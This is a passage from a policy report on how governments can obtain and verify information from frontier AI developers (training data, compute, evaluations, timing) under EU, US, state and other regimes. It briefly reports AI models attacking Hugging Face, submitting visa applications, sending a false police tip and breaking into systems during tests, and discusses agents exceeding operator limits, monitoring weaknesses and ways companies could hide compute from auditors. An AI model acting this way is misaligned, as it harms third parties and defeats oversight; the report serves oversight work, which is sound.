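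Even a court may struggle to get a full account of a developer's training data. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others.

Licences can forbid a company from naming its suppliers, and data protection law limits what it can share about people whose messages it holds. Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason not to disclose training data. Belfield writes that a company can gain an advantage from datasets its competitors don't know exist, and cites allegations that openness could also reveal copyrighted material and help people sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

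A forecaster can avoid much of this conflict by not asking about individual works, since whether Halden trained on a particular novel makes no difference to the forecast. The date of a web crawl might matter, because websites have been restricting crawlers. A company with an old crawl may have material that a newcomer can't collect. The Data Provenance Initiative found in 2024 that within a single year, sites had fully restricted over 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and over 28% of the text from its most important sources.

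### The EU template and California's AB 2013

The EU and California already require developers to publish information about training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to fill in a standard form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and lists 12 topics that developers must cover. The table compares both sets of requirements with what a forecaster needs.

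| What a forecaster needs | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One of three bands | Number of data points, as ranges or estimates |
| Repeated passes | No | No |
| Amount by subject | Types of content, without amounts | Types of data, without amounts |
| Hazardous material removed | Illegal content only | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it | Whether the developer used it |
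| Reinforcement learning tasks | A general description at most | Not a separate topic |
| Overlap with tests | No | No |
| Models used only inside the company | No | No |
| Due date | When the model goes on sale in the EU | Before public release in California |

The EU's middle band for text runs from one billion tokens to ten trillion, a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, both fall in the top band. The European Commission deliberately left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. Its question about removing illegal content also excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, which a forecaster would like to know about. The question may not cover removing a virology paper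 either, since publishing one is usually legal.

The template asks companies to list the most relevant websites they crawled, meaning the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. OpenAI gave categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", and Anthropic named no sites either. By August 2026, no provider had listed the specific sites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most companies that used Common Crawl also did not say which version they used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

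Companies have interpreted even the yes-or-no questions differently. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" when asked about its other products, among which it listed ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic answered "yes" to both questions. OpenAI may have taken "the model" to mean only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users yet. OpenAI also added a third option, "Other", to the question of whether it had licensed data commercially. It stated that the summary covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle, which could leave GPT-6.2 Astra without its own data figures.

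Compliance came late but has improved. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, and none came from a major developer. The number grew after 2 August, when the EU became able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while two small models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both. The grades partly reflect how well a summary helps people enforce their rights, so a forecaster might rank the summaries differently.

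The models for which the lab could find no summary included GPT-5.6 Sol and IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, although OpenAI may be relying on the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna to cover Sol. IBM had earned full marks for data disclosure in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a developer that answers one set of questions about its data may not answer another.

California's law has produced similarly broad answers. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI both describe their data in general groups, such as public material and data from third parties. Comparing filings can still raise useful questions. OpenAI told California that it began collecting data around 2018, but gave the EU a crawling period that starts in about March 2013, before the company existed. It may have obtained older pages that someone else had crawled,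 or used a different definition of collection, but an official would need to ask OpenAI to find out.

xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Popular AI, xAI claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. California replies that the law asks only for high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law for the time being, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

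Secrecy is a weaker argument against confidential reports than against publication. But *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, warns that a broad ruling for xAI could discourage other disclosure rules. CAIDP also argues that without data disclosure, nobody can tell whether a developer has removed material that could help someone make weapons. AB 2013 does little to solve that problem, since a company can report that it filtered its data for safety without saying what it removed.

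### A data request

The following request asks for figures that neither law requires and leaves out the details most likely to cause a lawsuit.

Governments should ask for details of each frontier model's training data before training starts and again after each training stage. The developer should report the number of unique tokens after filtering, the tokens processed, and the number of passes over each source that supplies more than 1% of the total. It should divide the unique tokens by subject, for this model and its previous one, using the government's classification program on a random sample of a million documents. It should also divide the tokens among web crawls, licensed or purchased data, users, staff, paid writers and AI models, and give the dates of the crawls. For hazardous material, it should list the subjects filtered, the method and the tokens removed, and say whether it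 has an unfiltered version. It should also give test scores for small models trained with and without the filter, and for a filtered model after someone has tried to restore the ability. For synthetic data, it should give the tokens by subject, the models that wrote them and how it checked the results. For user and staff data, it should describe the kinds of work covered and give the number of sessions for each. For each domain, it should give the number of distinct reinforcement learning tasks and environments, and the median time a skilled person would need per task. For each listed evaluation, it should search all training data for exact and reworded copies of the questions, then report the number found and the model's scores on the copied questions and on the rest. It should also say when it began training on tasks of the same kind and how much compute it has used on them. The developer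 should mark each figure as counted, estimated or unknown, and explain any missing records. It should not send the data itself, the names of licensors or lists of individual works.

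## When to ask, and under what legal power

Once officials know what to ask, they must decide when developers have to answer and find a legal power to require it. Early reports give more warning but contain more estimates and fewer measurements. As of the end of 2026, few governments can require a developer to say anything about a model before training starts.

### Due dates along one training run

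Suppose Halden uses a quarter of its new 400,000-chip cluster for its planned run of 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, pretraining takes 116 days, from 1 April to 26 July 2027. Post-training follows, staff start using the model on 1 October, and Halden releases it on 1 December.

| Due date | What Halden reports | Notice before release | How accurate the answers can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027, a month before training | Planned compute and dates, unique tokens, small-model results, predicted scores | 9 months | Inputs are roughly right; scores are forecasts |
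| 29 May, half the pretraining compute used | Loss, early scores, changes of plan | 6 months | Measured, but hard tests may show nothing yet |
| 26 July, end of pretraining | Actual compute and data, scores, reinforcement learning plan | 4 months | Pretraining inputs are final; scores will still rise |
| Each doubling of reinforcement learning compute | Scores, compute by domain | 2 to 4 months | Measured, and good for trends |
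| 1 October, first internal use | All listed evaluations, the work staff give the model | 2 months | Close to final |
| 1 November, a month before release | Final scores | 1 month | Best for the model as released |
| 1 March 2028, three months after release | Gains from better elicitation, errors in the first predictions | None | Shows how far to trust Halden's next forecast |

Even a rough first report can be useful. The formula in the earlier worked example predicts that Halden's current model, pretrained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would solve 44% of a set of programming tasks. For the planned run of 10^27 FLOP, it predicts 52%. If the run is half or twice as large as planned, the forecast changes only to 48% or 57%. Changes in post-training methods could affect it more, and Halden's staff may not know in March which methods they will use.

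The notice a government needs depends on the decision. The cyber agency needs six months to replace old hospital systems, so only the first two reports would come early enough if Halden's own model were the danger. The danger may instead be an open-weight model that follows six to ten months behind. In that case, the agency has the full six to ten months if it hears on 1 October, when Halden's model demonstrably has the ability. If it hears at release, it has four to eight months, which may not be enough.

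Harm can start inside the company, so governments need the report before the model's first internal use. A report due a month before release would come too late. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had not been released. Governments should therefore define first internal use carefully. A reasonable definition is the first time anyone outside the team training and testing the model uses it for work, or an AI agent running on it gets access to the company's code.

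Training runs often fall behind schedule, so reporting deadlines are better tied to compute and events than to calendar dates. Developers also keep training models after release, so a new report should be due whenever a developer has increased a released model's post-training compute by, say, a quarter.

### The 2024 US survey and proposed rule

The fullest US attempt at early reporting began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" AI models. On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports.

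The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out the process:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had under way or planned within six months. It would do the same for any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second and links faster than 300 gigabits a second.
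2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

A notice due on 15 January would have covered plans up to 15 July, including Halden's April run. If BIS had taken two weeks to send its questions, it would have had the answers by the end of February, a month before training and nine months before release. But if Halden had not decided on the run until 16 January, its first notice would have been due on 15 April, and BIS would have had the answers around 29 May, halfway through pretraining. A rule requiring notice within two weeks of a decision would remove most of that delay.

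The cluster threshold gave BIS a second way to notice a training run. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just above the threshold could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a company with one could start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly notices. The reporting burden on industry was small, as BIS thought at most 15 companies passed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

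The questions were less useful for forecasting than the schedule was. BIS had to ask about training plans, the ownership and security of model weights, the results of red-team tests (attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities), and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could have added training data and intended function, but the rule listed neither. The rule also gave little guidance on counting compute, beyond treating a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

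The legal basis was also awkward, because BIS had to connect its questions to the defence industry. It justified its safety questions partly by arguing that the military needs reliable products. Under a law written for AI, the government would not have to make that argument.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before Commerce had made the rule final. The power to demand information came from Congress, so another president could use it without Biden's order. But Congress renews most of the Defense Production Act for limited periods, so an official would first have to check that the relevant part was in force.

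### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU has the broadest reporting duties now in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Halden would know before it started training that its run would pass the threshold. Even if it waited until the run did so before notifying the Commission, that would be about 28 hours into training.

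The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The facts a forecaster wants are in the technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date but only has to give to the Commission's AI Office on request. It covers the training compute and time, the number of parameters, the model's intended tasks, and the type, origin, amount and selection of the data. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluation methods and results.

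The Code of Practice explains how providers can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter and Meta among the companies that declined to sign. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

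Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the EU market, and the Code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with the model beforehand. The Code also requires each signatory to define levels of risk for its models, to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far, and to state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. An official could compare these estimates across companies and, later, with what happened.

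The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power, on 2 August, to compel answers and fine companies. The largest remaining gap is internal use. The duties apply only when a provider puts its model on the EU market, so a company that used a model only for its own research could fall outside them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places stricter duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

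These quarterly summaries are the only regular reports on unreleased models that any of the three states is known to receive. But they are about risk, so Halden could conclude that its internal model posed little danger without giving any scores. SB 53 also uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to report how much they used.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. It notes that California still has to make important choices about how to apply the law, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. Asking for the scores behind each quarterly summary would be an easy improvement.

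New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as mostly similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and with incident reports due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

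Incident reports can reveal abilities that nobody had tested for, but the thresholds for reporting are high. California officials said SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

### Executive Order 14409 and the October incident rules

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by their cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of these capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other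 trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as the basis for mandatory licensing.

If the NSA, the cyber agency's American counterpart, ran the benchmark on every leading model, it would have a trend that no company could shape by choosing its own tests. The order also lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered, which could produce results before training ends.

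But 30 days is the maximum, and the order includes no request for information about compute, data or intended function, and no provision for models that a company plans to keep for itself. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate or if agencies define covered models too narrowly. The government has also applied pressure by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such pressure may persuade companies to volunteer information, but it gives officials no legal right to a particular figure on a particular date.

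Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. The statement is better understood as a firm demand than as a new law, although news reports described a new federal duty to report incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement. A few weeks earlier, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) had found no general US legal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that a company discovers in testing.

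The accompanying guidance from NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA is voluntary. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near-misses.

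Forecasters should use these reports as occasional evidence of new abilities, not as a trend, because the number of incidents reported depends on how much companies use their models and how closely they watch them. Even a company that reports promptly may detect an incident late. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September.

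### South Korea, China and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. As in California, the compute threshold mainly determines which developers are covered.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt models that a company develops without offering them publicly. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms and pass a security assessment, which is largely about prohibited content. Regulators can also ask where training data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it. A Chinese regulator could therefore learn more than an American one about a chatbot's data, but might learn nothing about an internal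 model.

The UK relies mainly on voluntary agreements for AISI to test models before release. If a developer refused access, AISI might be able to test the model only after its release.

### Bills before Congress

Three major bills would change the American position, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

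| Bill | Status | What the government would learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026, since revised | Capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, incidents and risks from internal use | By release, or after an incident |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Evidence for approving a model, including tests by independent organisations | Before release |
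| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft with one Republican backer | Results from government evaluators working inside companies | Before internal use or release |

The FRONTIER entry describes the July version, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the largest developers would have to give an independent verifier access to their unredacted records at any time. The verifier could see nearly everything a forecaster needs, but it would judge whether the company manages catastrophic risk well enough, and the government would not automatically receive the numbers. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incidents, whereas the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

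The SAFE AI Act would help forecasters most. Its evaluators would see models before staff used them widely, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's capabilities or inputs grow. CAISI couldn't enforce such a limit without regular figures for both, so the bill would probably produce a time series as a by-product. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

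Smaller bills would fill particular gaps. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A more forceful proposal would make developers hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details on request, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. This would give evaluators all the training data, but a forecaster needs only a summary, and storing the full data would create a much larger security risk.

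IFP wants Congress to require companies to report incidents and how they manage the risks of automating AI research, but to keep reporting data on trends voluntary. The law would then cover only the information that is less useful for forecasting. It would be better to require companies to report a few figures confidentially and let them decide what to publish.

### How the regimes cover the four kinds of information

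The table shows what each regime obtains or would have obtained. New York and Illinois share a row with California because their laws are similar.

| Regime | Compute | Evaluation results | Intended function | Training data | Earliest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US proposed rule | Runs and clusters above a threshold, with details on request | Red-team results | Not listed | Not listed | Up to six months before training |
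| EU AI Act and Code | Total | Methods and results | Intended tasks | Type, origin, amount and selection | Notice once the provider knows it will pass the threshold |
| California, New York, Illinois | Used only to decide who reports | Summaries of risk assessments | Intended uses | No | At release; quarterly for internal risks in California |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Government cyber tests | No | No | Up to 30 days before release to partners, if the developer agrees |
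| October 2026 US incident rules | No | Incidents only | No | No | After an incident |
| South Korea | Used only to decide who reports | Results of risk management | No | No | After passing the threshold |
| China | Not in the 2023 rules | Security assessment | Description of the service | Source, amount, type and labelling | Before public launch |
| UK | Voluntary | AISI's tests | Voluntary | Voluntary | By agreement |

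California's separate law on training data, covered in the previous section, partly fills one gap in the state's row. The larger gaps are in timing. Of these regimes, only the EU's gives a government a legal right to learn of a large run around the time it begins, and at that point it guarantees only a notification. None routinely collects any of the items that would improve a forecast most: scores from partly trained models, results from smaller models built the same way, and predictions for named tests.

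An EU official can close much of this gap by requesting the technical documentation soon after each notification and asking for updates at the dates in Halden's schedule. An American official has to rely mostly on voluntary agreements, which could specify the same dates. A company that already prepares the figures for the EU would need little extra work to send them to the US government.

### Thresholds and the developers they miss

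**Compute** is the only one of the three common thresholds that a government can apply before a model exists. But a compute threshold misses models that reach a dangerous ability with little compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. Distilled models can fall below it sooner.

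General compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Judging by its size and training data, the largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fiftieth of the American ones. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded about 22 times over.

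The counting rule also affects when a developer has to report. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would pass the 10^26 threshold only near the end of training, when most of the warning time has gone. A threshold based on planned compute would cover the same model before training started.

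**Revenue** thresholds spare small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a weak guide to what a company's models can do. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $200 million to $2 billion in 2027 isn't "large" until 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would put a developer in its "large" tier only if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would escape the stricter duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would exempt developers with revenue below $50 million altogether.

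**Capability** is closest to what governments care about, and a capability threshold covers cheap models as well as expensive ones. But someone has to build and test the model first. A cyber benchmark like the one in Executive Order 14409 also misses models that are dangerous only in biology and models whose developers never offer them for testing. That benchmark is classified, so outside forecasters can't tell how close the next model is to the threshold.

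Governments can use compute, test results and revenue together. Planned compute should decide who reports before training, with a lower threshold for biology models. A developer below that threshold should start reporting if its model scores as well on named tests as the best public model from a year earlier. Revenue can then determine how much detail a company has to provide, so that a small laboratory with a powerful model submits a page of figures while Google completes the full return.

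## Checking the reports and protecting what is in them

Suppose Halden reports that it pretrained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP when the true figure was 6 × 10^26. It could hide the difference by claiming that it used the missing half to serve customers, or by doing half the training on chips it never reported. Lifland argues that auditors therefore have to establish that a company used the chips they can see as it claims, and that it has no others. Officials can already do much of this checking without new technology.

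### Checks from cheap to costly

| Check | False report it would catch | What it would miss | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing figures within a report | Figures that can't all be true | False figures that agree with each other | Yes |
| Chip sales and cloud records | Chips left out of the report | What the chips did, and chips bought through intermediaries | Yes, if suppliers have to answer |
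| Power use and satellite images | A large unreported data centre | How the company used it | Yes, for large sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A lie that several employees know about | Mistakes nobody has noticed | Yes, with patchy legal protection |
| Outside audit of logs | Jobs in the wrong category | Jobs that never reached the logs | Partly |
| Government staff on site | Skipped tests, unreported internal models | Work done elsewhere | Short visits, yes |
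| Cryptographic evidence | A false account of how a model was trained | Chips that inspectors don't know about | No |

**Suppliers' records** are the best inexpensive check on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company earnings statements, analysts' estimates and news reports, but warns that its figures are no substitute for proprietary research. A government can ask the sellers directly. If they delivered 400,000 chips to Halden and its report lists 300,000, the official can ask the company to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as chips still in a warehouse.

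Rented chips are harder to count because a developer could split one training run into several jobs at different cloud companies, each too small to report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud companies could probably detect this. But each company sees only the jobs on its own chips, so a government would have to combine the companies' records.

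Power use is difficult to hide at this scale. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 400,000 chips need 800 megawatts. A company that reported only 100,000 chips at the site would struggle to explain its electricity bill, because that many chips need only 200 megawatts. Satellite images can also show substations and cooling equipment months before a cluster starts running. Neither electricity records nor satellite images reveal much about what the chips are doing, because a data centre running a model for customers can use about as much power as one training a model.

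The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation as things governments can verify now or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify than the allocation, which officials need people or logs to check.

**Employees** know things that no outside record contains. An official could ask three of Halden's engineers separately how long the run took and how many chips it used. A whistleblower can also expose deception that the company's own leaders don't know about. Dean and Larsen list such deception among the risks that remain even with good reporting rules.

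Whistleblower protections have gaps. According to IFP, California's SB 53 can protect employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law, but an employee who thinks a compute figure is misleading may not believe either of those things. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to the public. A reporting scheme should also protect anyone who tells the government that a filing is false or misleading, even if the error isn't dangerous.

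### Auditing the logs

An auditor can check how a company divides its compute by sampling jobs at random from its logs, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, and reading the code behind each one. If 40 of 1,000 sampled jobs labelled "serving customers" turn out to be training, the company has misclassified about 4% of the compute in that category, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The auditor should also multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and check whether the logs account for all of those chip-hours.

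Companies can accidentally overlook some of their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

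Dean and Larsen argue that their basic system of logging, classifying and outside auditing would not withstand a company with a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. The estimate assumes that the logs cover all the compute the company uses. It comes from an analysis of possible ways to cheat, not from a trial at a real company, and Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

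They worry most about work done on other companies' computers and about research that a company wrongly classifies as unrelated to capabilities. Both can happen without an explicit lie, because staff can stretch a definition a little further each month.

A 6% error is small enough for most forecasts, because understating compute by 6% changes −ln(Q) by only about 1% in the earlier formula with α at 0.2. But it could hide the compute used to train an entire model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, and 6% of that is 102,000. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, more than Halden used to pretrain its current model. An audit with this margin of error would therefore be more useful for forecasting trends than for enforcing a ban on large training runs.

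### Staff on site

ARI proposes a permanent oversight team for frontier developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The team would examine a company's safety practices while other officials tested the company's models. The testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing about it, and the examiners could find that the company had skipped a test it was supposed to run.

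IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside companies so that the government knows about major research projects and internal deployments. This would help forecasters a great deal, because someone on site could learn, long before the next quarterly report, that a new model was in daily use.

Examiners who spend years at one company may come to share its views or hope to work there. ARI would rotate them and restrict moves between examiners' jobs and the companies they examine. If private auditors later share the work, ARI would pass the companies' fees through a government fund and limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer.

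Permanent teams would need money, security clearances and usually a new law, but shorter audits can start sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A government could begin with an annual visit and add more if it found problems.

### Cryptographic evidence

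Cryptographic methods could let a developer prove how it trained a model to someone who doesn't trust it. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with four main steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps the code, settings, data order and saved versions from every large run.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run produced each one.
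4. They repeat short stretches of that run and check that the results match.

The sample can be small. If a company used 100,000 of its million chips for a secret run, inspectors who picked 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one chip from that run. But they would need a complete list of the company's chips, so the system still depends on tracking chip sales.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) extended this idea to data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method works because a model briefly becomes better at predicting text it has just trained on. By comparing saved versions of the model from before and after a stretch of training, a verifier can tell whether the developer used the text it listed. The method could expose a developer that claimed to have used a large dataset it had left out, but small amounts of undeclared text are much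 harder to detect, so a biosecurity agency couldn't rely on it to rule out a few thousand virology papers. The verifier also needs the data and the saved models, which a developer would probably show only on its own premises.

Some newer methods measure the hardware instead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current supplied to a chip matches the work its owner has declared. The check depends on reference recordings of known work, and it can fail without raising an alarm.

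None of these tools is ready for routine use. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to rely on shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to check. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and offering prizes for better methods. It also notes that a government may be able to enforce rules on its own companies by threatening legal action, without any new technology. Officials therefore don't need to wait for cryptographic tools before asking a domestic company for compute figures.

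### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

Outside reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report indicate how much private evidence can change a reader's judgement. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. The three reviewers, from METR, worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

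If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, there is less reason to expect low risk from each more capable model. But someone who read only the public version might have agreed that the risk was low and expected it to stay low.

METR had much wider access for its November work. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

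The public and private versions of the risk report also differed in how they described the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as speeding up research greatly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was true but far less useful to a forecaster than the number would have been. A forecaster who read "not yet by a factor of 2" and guessed 1.5 would have underestimated a year's progress by about a quarter.

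METR's terms also improved from October to November. In October, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing. In November, Anthropic redacted a great deal, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Governments should insist on the November terms for any outside review they rely on, and should see the unredacted version themselves.

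### Developers' objections

Trade secrets are the most serious objection and the reason for Anthropic's redactions. IFP thinks commercial concerns are manageable, partly because most or all leading companies in the US and China probably understand the general technical facts already. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. This argument is more convincing for general scaling laws than for one company's plans or how it divides its compute. Confidential filing protects these details too, as long as nobody leaks or steals them.

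Theft is a danger because an office that held every leading developer's plans would be a more tempting target than any one company. The best defence is to store less. Officials can read reward rules and samples of training tasks at the company and take away only the figures they need. Plans also become less sensitive with age, since a rival would pay much more to know the size of Halden's next run than the size of last year's.

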